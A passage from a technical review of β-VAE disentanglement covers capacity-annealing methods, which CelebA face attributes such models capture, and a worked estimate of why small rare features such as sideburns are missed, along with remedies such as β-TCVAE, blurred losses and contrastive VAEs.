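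DeVAE's score on dSprites also suggests which factors it had separated. A code with one perfect dimension each for horizontal and vertical position, and nothing else, would score 0.4. In the traversals, Wu, Mo and colleagues found clean dimensions for both positions, but the model still had difficulty with shape, size and rotation. They had chosen β = 40 to keep shape and rotation out of the second code, so the strong penalty does little to organise those factors.

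### Learning the weights

L-VAE has no target for the KL term. Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues train two weights together with the network by minimising

loss = R/σ₀² + KL/σ₁² + σ₀² + σ₁²

where R is the reconstruction error. The equivalent β is σ₀²/σ₁². The last two terms stop the model from reducing the loss simply by making both weights tiny.

For given values of R and KL, the best weights are σ₀² = √R, which minimizes R/σ₀² + σ₀², and similarly σ₁² = √KL. The equivalent β is then √(R/KL), so if the reconstruction error is four times the KL term, β is 2. The rule balances the sizes of the two losses but does not measure disentanglement. Enlarging the images would raise R and therefore β, even if the factors stayed the same.

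The learned β was 1.39 on dSprites, 1.05 on MPI3D (images of a robot arm), 2.34 on Falcor3D (a living room under varying light) and 0.95 on Isaac3D. The table shows the results for two of these datasets.

| Model | dSprites: mutual information gap | dSprites: reconstruction error | Isaac3D: mutual information gap | Isaac3D: reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.11 | 12.5 | 0.07 | 13.4 |
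| β = 2 | 0.30 | 25.0 | 0.22 | 17.1 |
| ControlVAE, C = 18 | 0.34 | 28.0 | 0.13 | 27.5 |
| DynamicVAE, C = 18 | 0.31 | 31.6 | 0.13 | 35.6 |
| L-VAE | 0.30 | 21.1 | 0.17 | 13.0 |

L-VAE reconstructed better than a β-VAE with β fixed at 2 on both data sets, but its mutual information gap was no higher. To test whether changing the weights during training mattered, Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues trained ordinary β-VAEs with β fixed at the values L-VAE had learned. Their reconstruction errors were close to L-VAE's on every data set except dSprites. Outside dSprites, most of the benefit may therefore come from finding a suitable β rather than from changing it during training.

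The method also still needs labels to compute the disentanglement score, which the team used to decide when to stop training. On dSprites, that score fell slightly after 50,000 iterations. The team trained L-VAE on about an eighth of the CelebA photographs as well, and showed traversals of nine dimensions, including one that makes people look older.

### Training at every β

In *Denoising Multi-β VAE*, Uppal, Takida and colleagues (2025) train one network over a range of β. At each training step they draw β at random between 0 and 1 and give it to the encoder and decoder as an extra input. The objective weights the reconstruction term by 1 − β and the KL term by β. Setting β = 0 gives a plain autoencoder, β = 0.5 gives an ordinary VAE, and β = 0.8 is equivalent to β = 4 in a standard β-VAE. At β = 1 only the KL term counts, and the code carries no information.

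Codes for high values of β give blurred pictures, so a second network, a diffusion model, learns to turn those codes step by step into codes for β = 0, which decode to sharp pictures. The diffusion model can add plausible detail that fits the rest of the picture, but it can't recover original detail that is missing from the code, although Uppal and colleagues describe the process as reversing the information loss. If a code contains nothing about a man's sideburns, for example, any sideburns in the sharp picture are guessed from the rest of the code.

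The encoder also differs from a standard one because, at each β, it uses the same noise width for every dimension and every image. This removes the differences in width that favour separate factors in the linear model, so the objective does not favour one factor per dimension. Uppal and colleagues nevertheless report disentanglement on a par with methods designed for it. Any alignment between factors and dimensions in their model must come from something other than the objective, such as the network or the way it trains. To edit faces, they move the code along a direction in latent space, which need not be a single dimension.

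### Who chooses the end point

None of these methods removes every choice about how much information to allow, though they move the choice to different places.

| Method | Factors a fixed β misses | Factors learned early | Who limits the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlVAE and DynamicVAE | Cleaner size; shape and rotation still weak | Clean in the original tests; some spreading in a later one | The user sets C |
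| DEFT | Scores improve by stage; rotation still hard | A low learning rate protects them | The user sets β for each stage |
| DeVAE | Little sign of cleaner shape or rotation | Information rises fairly steadily | The user sets β for both codes |
| L-VAE | No clear gain over a well-chosen fixed β | Score falls slightly late in training on dSprites | The loss sizes set β; labels decide when to stop |
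| Denoising Multi-β VAE | Less disentangled codes at low β keep more detail | Each β has its own code | The user picks β after training |

There are two rough guidelines for C. Shao, Lin and colleagues recommend a value no higher than the KL term of an ordinary VAE trained on the same images. Shao, Yang and colleagues add a lower limit of log₂ N bits for a data set of N images, which is the information needed to tell the images apart. For dSprites this is 19.5 bits, or 13.5 nats, so their target of 20 nats was well above this minimum.

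The lower limit depends on the number of images, not their content. When Shao and colleagues trained on 30,000 images each of shapes, chairs and handwritten digits, the codes carried an estimated 14.7 to 15.0 bits for each dataset, close to log₂ 30,000. For CelebA the lower limit would be 12.2 nats, while the ordinary VAE in *ControlVAE* used 127 nats. The guidelines leave such a wide range that users still have to choose C by trial.

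Even small changes in C can matter. In *ControlVAE*, raising the final C on dSprites from 16 to 19 nats lowered the stricter score from 0.464 to 0.422. A target of 18 nats also transferred poorly to Isaac3D, where both controlled models did worse than a model with β fixed at 2 on reconstruction and the mutual information gap.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback*, use a diffusion model to set the schedule. They multiply a base value of C by the ratio of the entropy of the true image's pixel values to that of a partly denoised version. As the noise disappears, the ratio and C both rise. If the denoised image finally matches the true one, the ratio is 1 and C ends at the base value. The user still has to set the base value and a maximum.

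Factor labels make it easier to choose the β for each stage, because a user can measure the β at which each factor enters the code. 3D Chairs has no such labels, so Wu and colleagues lowered β gradually and looked for points where the code suddenly began gaining information faster. They had to pick the stages, β = 36, 16 and 1, from the resulting curve by hand. With these stages, their method DEFT found one more interpretable property than CascadeVAE, the orientation of the chair legs.

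### Reading a schedule from its KL curves

A plot of each dimension's KL during training can show whether the schedule suits the data. In a good run on dSprites, such as the DynamicVAE run that Shao and colleagues plot, the model learns the factors in the familiar order, starting with position, and the total KL stays close to C throughout.

| Problem | Signs in the curves | What to check |
|---|---|---|
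| Ramp too fast | Several curves leave zero together; the total overshoots C; β drops sharply or oscillates | Whether traversals of the new dimensions mix factors |
| Ramp too slow | Curves settle soon after each rise in C, then stay flat for most of the wait | Whether a faster ramp gives the same order and scores |
| Stopped too early | Late curves are still near zero or have just begun to rise; β is still well above 1 | Whether more capacity makes missing details appear |
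| C too high | A spare dimension becomes active, or an old one loses KL, while reconstruction barely improves | Whether two traversals change the same factor |

Two factors with similar thresholds can enter together even on a slow ramp, as the x and y positions do on dSprites. Two curves rising at once are therefore a reason to check the traversals, but they don't prove there was a mistake. In a controlled model, β helps identify a run that stopped too early because it shows how much one more nat would improve the reconstruction.

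*ControlVAE* tested the speed of the ramp directly, with a final C of 16 nats and a rise every 5,000 iterations:

| Rise in C per step (nats) | Iterations to reach 16 nats | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,550,000 | 0.437 |
| 0.10 | 775,000 | 0.433 |
| 0.15 | 517,000 | 0.464 |
| 0.20 | 388,000 | 0.430 |

The fastest ramp did worst, as expected, but the slower ones were hardly better, and there is no steady trend. The 0.15 setting's lead is also uncertain, because the paper gives its rotation score as 0.10 in one place and 0.02 in another. The lower figure would reduce its average to 0.447. Within this range, the speed of the ramp seems to matter little. The original ramp was about six times faster than the fastest one here, so the test cannot show whether that speed was too high.

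Short training can also end before a slow ramp reaches its target. At DynamicVAE's original speed, C reaches only 8 nats after 300,000 iterations, the most that Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues allowed in their comparison. If they kept that speed, their DynamicVAE models never came near the 18-nat target, which would help explain the high reconstruction errors.

A factor may not show up in the KL curves if it enters a dimension already in use, as shape sometimes does. Information can also spread between two active dimensions without changing either curve much. With labels, measuring the share of each factor captured by its best dimension reveals both problems more directly. Without labels, the best check is to save the model at several values of C and compare the traversals.

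## Faces: which attributes are learned, and the case of sideburns

CelebA has no list of true factors, so researchers name a face dimension by looking at its traversal. Other people might choose different names, and a factor that nobody names may still be in the code. Even so, head angle, background, skin and hair recur across the published lists, and no list for a β-VAE includes facial hair.

### The factors that studies have named

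Higgins and colleagues trained a β-VAE with β = 250 and 32 latent dimensions, and found separate dimensions for azimuth (how far the head turns to the left or right), smiling, the fringe, skin colour and image saturation. Another dimension combined age with gender, turning an elderly man into a younger woman. The β-VAE did not learn a clean dimension for sunglasses, although InfoGAN sometimes did. The ordinary VAE mixed its factors much more. One of its dimensions changed azimuth together with emotion, glasses and gender, and its fringe dimension also changed baldness and head size.

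Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2019), in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, published a fuller list. They trained models with β from 1 to 16 and chose β = 8, which gave the most disentangled factors while keeping the image quality acceptable. They labelled 16 of the model's 32 dimensions:

| Part of the picture | Dimensions and what they change |
|---|---|
| Background | 2 (colour), 8 (colour), 25 (darkness) |
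| Head | 1 (azimuth), 14 (jawline) |
| Hair | 3 (position of the parting), 5 (direction), 12 (length), 20 (style) |
| Skin | 4 (colour), 19 (tone) |
| Gender | 23 |
| Sunglasses | 22 |
| Mixed | 26 (hairline and skin tone), 28 (lighting direction and rotation), 32 (hair size, hair colour and smiling) |

Smiling, which had its own dimension in the β = 250 model, appears here only in the mixed dimension 32. The background takes three dimensions, although a person describing a face would probably not mention it. The linear model predicts this kind of result, because the background fills much of the picture.

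The two values of β are not on the same scale. Ramesh and colleagues write that they divided the reconstruction error by the number of pixel values, which is 12,288. Taken literally, this is equivalent to a noise variance of 6,144 and sets the variance threshold for encoding a factor at 8 × 6,144, or about 49,000. Pixel values between 0 and 1 can have a total variance of at most 3,072, so such a model would encode nothing. They must have also scaled the KL term or measured the error differently. They also annealed the KL weight, raising β from 0 to its final value over the first million of 1.5 million training updates.

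In the same model, several dimensions lined up with the directions in which the decoder changes the picture most, as the argument from diagonal posteriors predicts. But apart from three closely aligned dimensions, alignment was a poor predictor of whether traversing a dimension changed just one nameable attribute.

Two other models use capacity annealing rather than a fixed β alone. In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) raised the capacity to 125 nats and added a penalty on statistical dependence between dimensions. Fourteen dimensions became active, and the paper describes five of them. In *Learning Disentangled Joint Continuous and Discrete Representations*, Dupont (2018) used 32 continuous dimensions and one discrete variable that can take ten values. A dash in the table means that the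 paper does not name the factor.

| Factor | Higgins and colleagues | Ramesh and colleagues | Lang and colleagues | Dupont |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azimuth | Own dimension | Own dimension | Own dimension | Own dimension |
| Background | – | Three dimensions | Own dimension | Own dimension (colour) |
| Skin | Own dimension | Two dimensions | Shared with lighting | – |
| Hair | Fringe | Four dimensions | Style and colour together | – |
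| Gender | Shared with age | Own dimension | Own dimension | – |
| Age | Shared with gender | – | – | Own dimension |
| Smiling | Own dimension | Shared with hair | – | – |
| Glasses | Not clean | Own dimension (sunglasses) | – | – |
| Facial hair | – | – | – | – |

A dash is weak evidence that a factor is missing, because Lang and colleagues describe only five of their 14 active dimensions and Dupont gives only examples. The complete row of dashes for facial hair is stronger evidence, especially given the long list from Ramesh and colleagues.

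A dimension named after a factor may also cover only part of it. In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, the β-VAE had difficulty drawing complete baldness or a narrow face when traversals reached unusual values, and its gender dimension also changed face width. β-TCVAE, a variant that puts the extra penalty only on dependence between dimensions, extrapolated better and found 15 attributes.

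### Fewer attributes at higher β

*NashAE* (2022) reports results consistent with the 2017 warning from Higgins and colleagues that a high β can lose factors that change few pixels. It uses AUROC to measure how well each dimension detects each CelebA attribute. AUROC is the probability that a random picture with the attribute gets a higher value on that dimension than a random picture without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper counts an attribute as captured if at least one dimension reaches 0.75.

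| β | Attributes captured (average of three runs) | Disentanglement score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 0.158 |
| 50 | 2.67 | 0.287 |
| 100 | 2.33 | 0.351 |
| 250 | 2.00 | 0.307 |

As β rose from 1 to 100, the code became cleaner but captured fewer attributes. At β = 250, it was less clean and captured fewer attributes than at 100. The lost attributes may still have been in the code, because an attribute isn't counted if its information is spread over several dimensions and none of them reaches 0.75 alone.

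### The missing test

No published study seems to report whether a β-VAE's code contains sideburns. In the closest study, *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) predicted CelebA's labels from the whole code. For each label, they took the average code of the pictures with the attribute and subtracted the average code of those without it. They then measured how far each new picture's code lay along the direction of this difference, and used a cut-off learned from the training pictures to predict whether the picture had the attribute.

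Kumar and colleagues report results for the 12 labels whose accuracy varied most between methods. Between β = 1 and β = 8, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 80.5% for Male, from 70.2% to 63.7% for Wavy Hair, and from 87.3% to 85.3% for No Beard. Sideburns is not among the 12, and they say only that accuracy on the other labels stayed about the same.

That stability is uninformative for a label as rare as Sideburns, which applies to 11,449 of CelebA's 202,599 pictures (5.65%), according to *SwordBench* (2026). For example, the printed accuracy for hats was 95.8% at both β = 1 and β = 8. *Imbalanced Deep Learning by Minority Class Incremental Rectification* (2018) lists 19 pictures without a hat for every one with a hat, so always answering "no" would already score about 95%.

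### Estimating the pixel variance of sideburns

Without a direct test, the linear model can at least suggest when sideburns are worth encoding. It needs their pixel variance, λ, which depends on three quantities:

1. Area. Suppose each sideburn covers 12 pixels of a 64 by 64 picture. Two sideburns cover 24 pixels, and with three colour values per pixel they change 72 values.
2. Contrast. Suppose they darken each of these values by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.
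3. Prevalence. A yes/no factor present in a share p of the pictures has variance p(1 − p). For p = 0.0565 this is 0.053.

Multiplying the area by the squared contrast and the variance gives λ = 72 × 0.04 × 0.053, or about 0.15. For comparison, suppose background brightness changes 6,000 values with a standard deviation of 0.25. Its λ is 6,000 × 0.0625 = 375, about 2,400 times as large.

The linear model drops a factor when βσ² reaches the factor's λ, where σ² is the decoder's pixel-noise variance. Sideburns have λ = 0.15, so the model drops them even at β = 1 if σ² = 1, but only when β is above about 15 if σ² = 0.01. It would keep background brightness, which has λ = 375, up to β = 375 in the first case and β = 37,500 in the second.

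The smaller noise variance is realistic. *Dataset Pruning from First Principles* (2026) uses a CelebA VAE with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 (a variance of 0.01), though the formula applies only roughly to this model because its loss has additional terms. Higgins and colleagues do not state the noise variance of their face model. At β = 250, sideburns would pass the threshold only if σ² were below about 0.0006 (a standard deviation below about 6 grey levels out of 255).

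The result is sensitive to the assumptions, especially the contrast, because λ grows with its square:

| Assumption changed | λ | Dropped above this β, if σ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 15 |
| Contrast of 0.1 (light hair) | 0.04 | 4 |
| Contrast of 0.4 (dark hair on pale skin) | 0.61 | 61 |
| Pictures of 128 by 128 pixels | 0.61 | 61 |
| Half of all pictures have sideburns | 0.72 | 72 |
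| Sideburns change 6,000 values | 12.8 | 1,280 |

None of these changes brings sideburns close to the background. The estimate is therefore much better evidence that sideburns come late in the order of learning than it is for any particular value of β.

A result from Lang and colleagues allows a rough check of the formula at high β. Their β-VAE with β = 150 had one active dimension and nearly twice the reconstruction error of an ordinary VAE. If their error term is half the squared error summed over pixels, σ² is 1 and the threshold is 150. A factor like background brightness, at 375, would survive, but few others would. The formula does worse for their ordinary VAE, since it implies that every dimension should be active and they found ten.

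### Why sideburns are hard to learn

The small area of sideburns is the largest obstacle to learning them. In the table above, spreading them over 6,000 values multiplies λ by about 83, while making them as common as possible multiplies it by less than five. Glasses are nearly as rare, appearing in one picture in 15, but if they change 360 values by 0.3, their λ is about 2, or 13 times that of sideburns. This fits the published lists, where one β-VAE has a sunglasses dimension and another has no clean one.

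Rarity reduces λ and also gives the network few examples to learn from. *SwordBench* reports 9,156 pictures with sideburns in the training split, so a batch of 100 pictures contains about six. A dimension for sideburns would have nothing to encode for the other 94, so its average KL could be low even if it worked perfectly for the six.

Sideburns also correlate with other attributes. CelebA labels 99.9% of the people with sideburns as male. In the sample used for *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019), 94% of the people with blond hair were women, so blond sideburns should be especially rare. Since about 42% of CelebA's pictures carry the Male label, roughly 13.5% of the men have sideburns. A decoder given only a person's gender does best by darkening the area in front of every man's ears by 0.135 × 0.2, or about 0.03. A traversal of the gender dimension can then show faint sideburns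 even though the code doesn't record which men have them.

This correlation with gender does little to remove the need for a separate dimension for sideburns. Most men don't have them, so gender accounts for only about 8% of their variance. Overlap with nearby hair may matter more. If sideburns often come with a beard or dark hair, the direction of greatest variance changes all of these at once, and a β-VAE tends to follow such directions. In a generative adversarial network, another kind of image generator, Ramesh and colleagues found that hair colour and facial hair changed together along one of the directions that changed a face most.

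The last obstacle is that a β-VAE has only continuous dimensions, while the label is yes or no. Encoding whether a picture has sideburns takes at most 0.22 nats on average, because the answer is nearly always "no". At β = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the linear formula gives 1.37 nats for a Gaussian factor with the same λ. A yes-or-no code would use those 0.22 nats to reduce reconstruction loss by 7.7 nats, so it would be worth including up to a β of about 35 instead of 15. A real encoder may do better than the linear formula because it can use different noise widths for different pictures. Sideburns also vary in length and thickness, so a continuous dimension suits them better than the label suggests.

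Dupont found stronger evidence of this problem with handwritten digits. Digit type stayed entangled with continuous factors such as slant, both at a fixed β and with capacity annealing. When Dupont added a discrete variable, the model did not use it at first, and when all variables shared one rising capacity target, the continuous dimensions used all the capacity. The discrete variable carried information only after Dupont gave it its own target. On CelebA, its ten values represented different facial identities rather than an attribute such as sideburns. *Commutator-Induced Uncertainty in VAEs* (Dehdarirad, Felsberg and colleagues, 2026) also keeps discrete factors in a separate variable, so that a change of category isn't modeled as a continuous transformation.

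### How a probe would find sideburns

A probe, a separate predictor used to recover a factor from the code, can score well on sideburns by using gender alone. A dimension that recorded gender perfectly and nothing else would have an AUROC of about 0.81 for the Sideburns label, because nearly everyone with sideburns is a man and 62% of the people without them are women. By the 0.75 criterion alone, this dimension would count as having captured sideburns.

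The following test avoids that mistake:

1. Pair each man with sideburns with a man without them who has similar hair colour, age, head angle and beard. CelebA has labels for most of these, but head angle needs a separate estimate.
2. Have people check the labels of the chosen pictures.
3. Encode the pictures, and train a predictor on the whole code. Test it on new pairs, where guessing gives 50%.
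4. Train the same kind of predictor on each dimension alone, and note the best and second-best results.
5. As a control, train a predictor on the pictures themselves. If it fails too, the labels or the number of pictures are inadequate, and a failure with the code means nothing.

The results below are invented to show how to read the test. The score in the first column is the average of the accuracy on people with sideburns and the accuracy on people without them.

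| Whole code, all pictures | Whole code, paired men | Best dimension, paired men | Second-best dimension, paired men | Likely state of the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Absent; the code records only gender |
| 84% | 66% | 54% | 53% | Partly recoverable, without its own dimension |
| 84% | 66% | 65% | 51% | Perhaps its own dimension |

Kumar and colleagues based their SAP score (separated attribute predictability) on the gap between the best and second-best dimensions. They point out that a dimension with a large gap can still encode two factors, especially if the factors are correlated. The dimension in the last row might mainly encode beards that the pairing failed to match. A traversal could settle this. Lang and colleagues turn traversals into heat maps by measuring how much each pixel varies across the traversal and averaging over 1,000 pictures. If the dimension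 encodes sideburns, the bright areas should lie in front of the ears.

Label errors can hide a factor that the model has learned. When Wu and colleagues checked other facial-hair labels, they judged the label wrong for 57.4% of the pictures marked Goatee and 9.6% of those marked Mustache. They found the labels ambiguous when facial hair is short. At the error rate for Goatee, a dimension that perfectly separated real goatees from everything else would have an AUROC of only about 0.71 against CelebA's labels, so it would not meet *NashAE*'s criterion.

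The number of pictures also limits the test. The standard test split has 926 pictures with sideburns, so pairing each with a picture without them gives about 1,850 pictures. Chance alone can move the accuracy by about 2 percentage points in either direction, so a result of 51% would not be evidence that the code contains information about sideburns.

A predictor's accuracy also depends on whether it receives the means or the sampled values. Suppose that sideburns shift the mean of one dimension by 0.05 while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If nothing else affects that mean, a predictor given the means can detect sideburns perfectly. The decoder receives the noisy samples, in which a picture with sideburns has a higher value than one without only 51% of the time. A predictor given the means can therefore find traces that the decoder cannot use, and testing on samples as well shows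 whether this has happened.

### What more capacity could mend

If sideburns are absent because βσ² is above 0.15, capacity annealing with a high enough final C should help, since the threshold falls as C rises. How high C must be depends on the other factors. Suppose the model has 32 dimensions, one for sideburns and 31 for other orthogonal factors whose pixel variances have a geometric mean of 10. When the threshold reaches 0.15, these 31 factors carry about 2.1 nats each on average, or 65 nats in total. The 50 nats that Burgess and colleagues set for CelebA would then be too little to learn sideburns, but the 125 nats that Lang and colleagues used would be more than enough.

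A user who wants small details has to add dimensions as well as raise C, because extra capacity isn't enough if there is no dimension left to use. In the linear model, 32 dimensions go to the 32 patterns that change the pixels most, and sideburns are unlikely to be among them. When Lucas and colleagues gave a face model 500 dimensions, it used 97% of them at σ² = 1, so faces contain far more than 32 details worth encoding. Even with C at 125 nats, Lang and colleagues' model left a squared reconstruction error of about 120 per picture, roughly 800 times the estimated variance of sideburns.

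Annealing doesn't change the reconstruction loss, so details enter the code in the same order. Sideburns would still come after every larger variation in the background. Annealing also doesn't change how often sideburns occur, which factors they occur with, or the continuous form of the code. With extra capacity, the model may encode sideburns in a dimension that already encodes beards or hair. It would then reconstruct sideburns correctly, but no single dimension would let a user add or remove them.

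## Ways to recover attributes that a β-VAE misses

Capacity annealing changes how much information the code can carry, but the model may still use that capacity to encode the background rather than a small attribute such as a mustache. Some researchers have tried to change this by altering the penalty, the way the loss compares images, or the training data, and others have added labels.

### Penalising only the dependence between dimensions

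Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (2018), split the KL term into three parts:

KL term = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The KL term is the average of ln q(z|x) − ln p(z). Adding and subtracting ln q(z) and ln ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ), then grouping the logarithms in pairs, gives the three parts. The split requires a prior with independent dimensions, which the standard Gaussian has.

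Chen and colleagues' split has the same first part as Kim and Mnih's, I(x; z), the information in the code, but divides the second part in two. One of the two new parts, the total correlation, measures how strongly the dimensions depend on one another across the data set. It is zero if they are independent, and 0.22 nats for two Gaussian dimensions with a correlation of 0.6. The other, the dimension-wise KL, measures how far each dimension's values, pooled across the data set, depart from the prior.

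β multiplies the whole KL term, so a β-VAE penalises all three parts equally. Chen and colleagues wanted to penalise only dependence between dimensions, so their β-TCVAE applies β to the total correlation and leaves the other weights at 1. For an invented code of 20 nats, the penalties would be:

| Part of the KL term | Size (nats) | β-VAE, β = 6 | β-TCVAE, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 15 | 90 | 15 |
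| Total correlation | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Dimension-wise KL | 4 | 24 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 120 | 25 |

Three quarters of the β-VAE's penalty here is on information. If encoding a mustache takes 0.5 nats of information, it must improve reconstruction by 3 nats to be worthwhile in the β-VAE, but by only 0.5 nats in the β-TCVAE.

In the linear model with independent Gaussian factors, the ordinary VAE's best code can already have a total correlation of zero, so penalizing total correlation more heavily changes nothing. The threshold for dropping a factor therefore stays at σ² instead of rising with β. By the earlier estimate for σ² = 0.01, a β-VAE drops sideburns once β passes 15, while a β-TCVAE keeps them at any β, provided a dimension is free. With σ² = 1, both models drop them, because a β-TCVAE cannot recover a detail that is too small for an ordinary VAE to encode.

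The new weight can also separate two factors that change the image equally. Suppose both are uniform with variance 1, and the noise is small. If each factor has its own dimension, the total correlation is 0 and the dimension-wise KL is 0.353 nats. Mixing them at 45 degrees raises the total correlation to 0.307 and lowers the dimension-wise KL to 0.046, because a sum of two uniform values is closer to a Gaussian. The sum of the two terms is still 0.353, so a β-VAE penalizes both codes equally. A β-TCVAE with β = 6 has a penalty of 0.35 for the separate code and 1.89 for the mixed one. This does not help with Gaussian factors, because two independent Gaussians with equal variance remain independent when rotated.

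Training needs an estimate of q(z), which depends on every image in the data set. Chen and colleagues estimate it from each batch, using weights to correct for each sampled code always coming from an image in that batch. The estimate is biased but needs no extra network. Kim and Mnih independently proposed FactorVAE, which has an equivalent objective but trains a second network to estimate the total correlation.

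β-TCVAE had the highest median mutual information gap on dSprites and on rendered 3D faces. Chen and colleagues introduced this score in the same paper as β-TCVAE. However, the lower half of its runs on dSprites could score poorly. Removing the penalty on information made no significant difference, which suggests that the weight on total correlation matters most.

Correlated factors are harder to disentangle. When Chen and colleagues made some combinations of head angles up to four times as common as others, fewer runs produced a disentangled code, although β-TCVAE still did better than the β-VAE. Correlations in CelebA can be far stronger, since nearly everyone with sideburns is a man.

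### The mustache comparison

Chen and colleagues compared four of the 15 attributes that β-TCVAE found on CelebA, including a mustache, with the most similar dimensions of a β-VAE. In the preprint, *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, the β-VAE has no mustache dimension, and the ordinary VAE's closest dimension also changes the smile.

Chen and colleagues compared the traversals only by eye and did not test whether a classifier could recover mustaches from either code. The β-VAE's code may therefore contain some information about mustaches even if no single dimension represents them.

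The mustache traversal runs from 0 to −6, well past the usual limit of −3. A rare attribute can reasonably occupy one end of a dimension. If 5% of people have it, for example, their codes could fill the values below about −1.6. But only about one in a billion values drawn from the prior is below −6, so the far end of the row shows how the decoder extrapolates rather than how it draws typical people with mustaches.

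The mustache dimension may also encode glasses. The preprint's traversals at β = 15 include one labelled "Mustache (shared with Glasses)" and another labelled "Glasses (shared with Mustache)", which suggests a single dimension with a mustache at one end and glasses at the other. A user could still add a mustache by moving in one direction, but the dimension would have no good value for a man with both. Total correlation does not penalise this sharing, because it measures dependence between dimensions, not how many attributes one dimension holds.

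The other labels include baldness, azimuth, side-swept bangs, face width and eye shadow, but not sideburns. On 3D Chairs, β-TCVAE also learned the material and the rotation of swivel legs, which the β-VAE missed. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the lower penalty on information, since both properties change the picture only subtly.

### Changing how the loss compares pictures

β-TCVAE still scores reconstructions pixel by pixel, so it still depends on the distances between images that Michlo and colleagues emphasise. Their measure, the perceived distance, is the reconstruction loss when the decoder outputs one picture in place of another. For squared error, this is the average squared difference between their pixels.

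Perceived distances can predict the order of learning before any training. Michlo and colleagues sampled at least 50,000 pairs of dSprites images for each factor, with the two images in a pair differing only in that factor. The last column converts their averages into the pixel variance λ used in the linear model:

| Factor | Average squared difference per pixel | Approximate λ |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical position | 0.0584 | 116 |
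| Horizontal position | 0.0559 | 111 |
| Size | 0.0250 | 43 |
| Shape | 0.0214 | 29 |
| Rotation | 0.0172 | 34 |

The distances give the same order as Burgess and colleagues' experiment with the true factors. The conversion puts rotation slightly ahead of shape because the distances leave out pairs of images with the same shape, which make up a third of random pairs. The two values are so close that it is not surprising that their order varies between trained models. In 3D Shapes, a set of rendered rooms, the wall and floor colours have average distances of about 0.11, compared with only 0.02 for the object's shape. Large surfaces dominate these distances, as backgrounds do in photographs of faces.

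XYSquares, the data set that Michlo and colleagues built to make VAEs fail, works like their example of a chess piece moving from square to square. Each picture is 64 by 64 pixels and contains a red, a green and a blue square, each 8 pixels wide. Each square can take eight horizontal and eight vertical positions, which makes six factors and 262,144 pictures. Neighbouring positions do not overlap, so moving one square along one axis changes 128 of the 12,288 pixel values, whether it moves one place or seven. The average squared difference is 0.0104 in every case.

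A β-VAE did far worse on XYSquares than on four standard data sets, even at the best of eight values of β and two code sizes. So did Ada-GVAE, a weakly supervised model that learns from pairs of pictures in which some factors may be the same. Changing one latent dimension produced no recognisable change in a single factor.

Two further experiments restored some overlap. When Michlo and colleagues moved the grid positions closer together, reducing the spacing from 8 pixels towards 1, disentanglement improved. They then returned to the original pictures and changed the loss instead:

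loss = D(x, x̂) + 3,969 × D(blur(x), blur(x̂))

Here x̂ is the reconstruction and D is the average squared difference. The blur replaces each pixel with the average over a window of 63 by 63 pixels, so even squares on opposite sides of the picture overlap after blurring. D is therefore smaller between squares at nearby positions than between squares far apart. Over five repeats, both models disentangled the factors much better with this loss than with the ordinary one.

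This is good evidence that pixel overlap matters, because the second experiment changed only the loss, not the pictures or their factors. But rotating the code leaves the distances between its means unchanged, so distances cannot explain why factors align with single dimensions. That alignment, which Michlo and colleagues call accidental, seems to come largely from the diagonal posterior.

Michlo and colleagues did not test faces, and their blur would probably make sideburns harder to learn. If the blur averages over most of the picture, a patch's λ grows roughly with the square of its area rather than with the area itself, which favours the background even more. Giving more weight to errors in front of the ears would work better for sideburns. At β = 250 and σ² = 0.01, the linear model's threshold is 2.5, so multiplying the squared error in that region by 17 would put sideburns just above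 the threshold.

The drawback is that a user would need to decide that sideburns matter, and know where they appear, before choosing the weights. Michlo and colleagues accept this limitation in their own method too, and argue that better disentanglement with current VAEs will require a researcher to adapt the distances to the task.

### Comparing faces with a background set

Abid and Zou (2019), in *Contrastive Variational Autoencoder Enhances Salient Features*, keep the pixel loss and use a second set of pictures to point the model towards an attribute. The target set contains the attribute and the background set does not. To study glasses, for example, they used the CelebA pictures of people wearing glasses as the target set and all the others as the background. The model works as follows:

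1. One encoder produces a code s for the features of interest, and another produces a code z for everything else.
2. For a target picture, the decoder receives both s and z.
3. For a background picture, it receives z, with zeros in place of s.
4. Training adds up the VAE objectives for the two sets, with an extra penalty on dependence between s and z.

The decoder has to draw faces without glasses using z alone, so z must carry ordinary variation such as skin colour and pose. That leaves s free to encode whatever else the target pictures need.

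When the target was glasses, one dimension of s changed their direction and the other changed their transparency or presence. When the target was hats, the two dimensions changed colour and position. Abid and Zou also decoded pictures from s alone, with z set to zero. The pictures for glasses showed mostly the glasses, while those for hats showed the hat and some facial features.

An ordinary VAE with two latent dimensions, trained on CelebA, mainly encoded skin colour, the background and the direction of the face. When it was trained only on people with glasses, one dimension captured dark versus light or absent glasses, but varying that dimension also changed skin and background colour. Comparison with a background set therefore has a benefit beyond that of selecting the right pictures.

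The evidence from faces is again visual, but Abid and Zou measured the effect on other data. They placed handwritten digits over photographs of grass that had twice the digits' contrast, and used other grass photographs as the background set. They computed a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when codes for the same digit cluster together. The score was 0.009 for an ordinary VAE and 0.337 for the contrastive one. For gene activity in blood cells before and after a transplant, the scores were 0.012 and 0.227.

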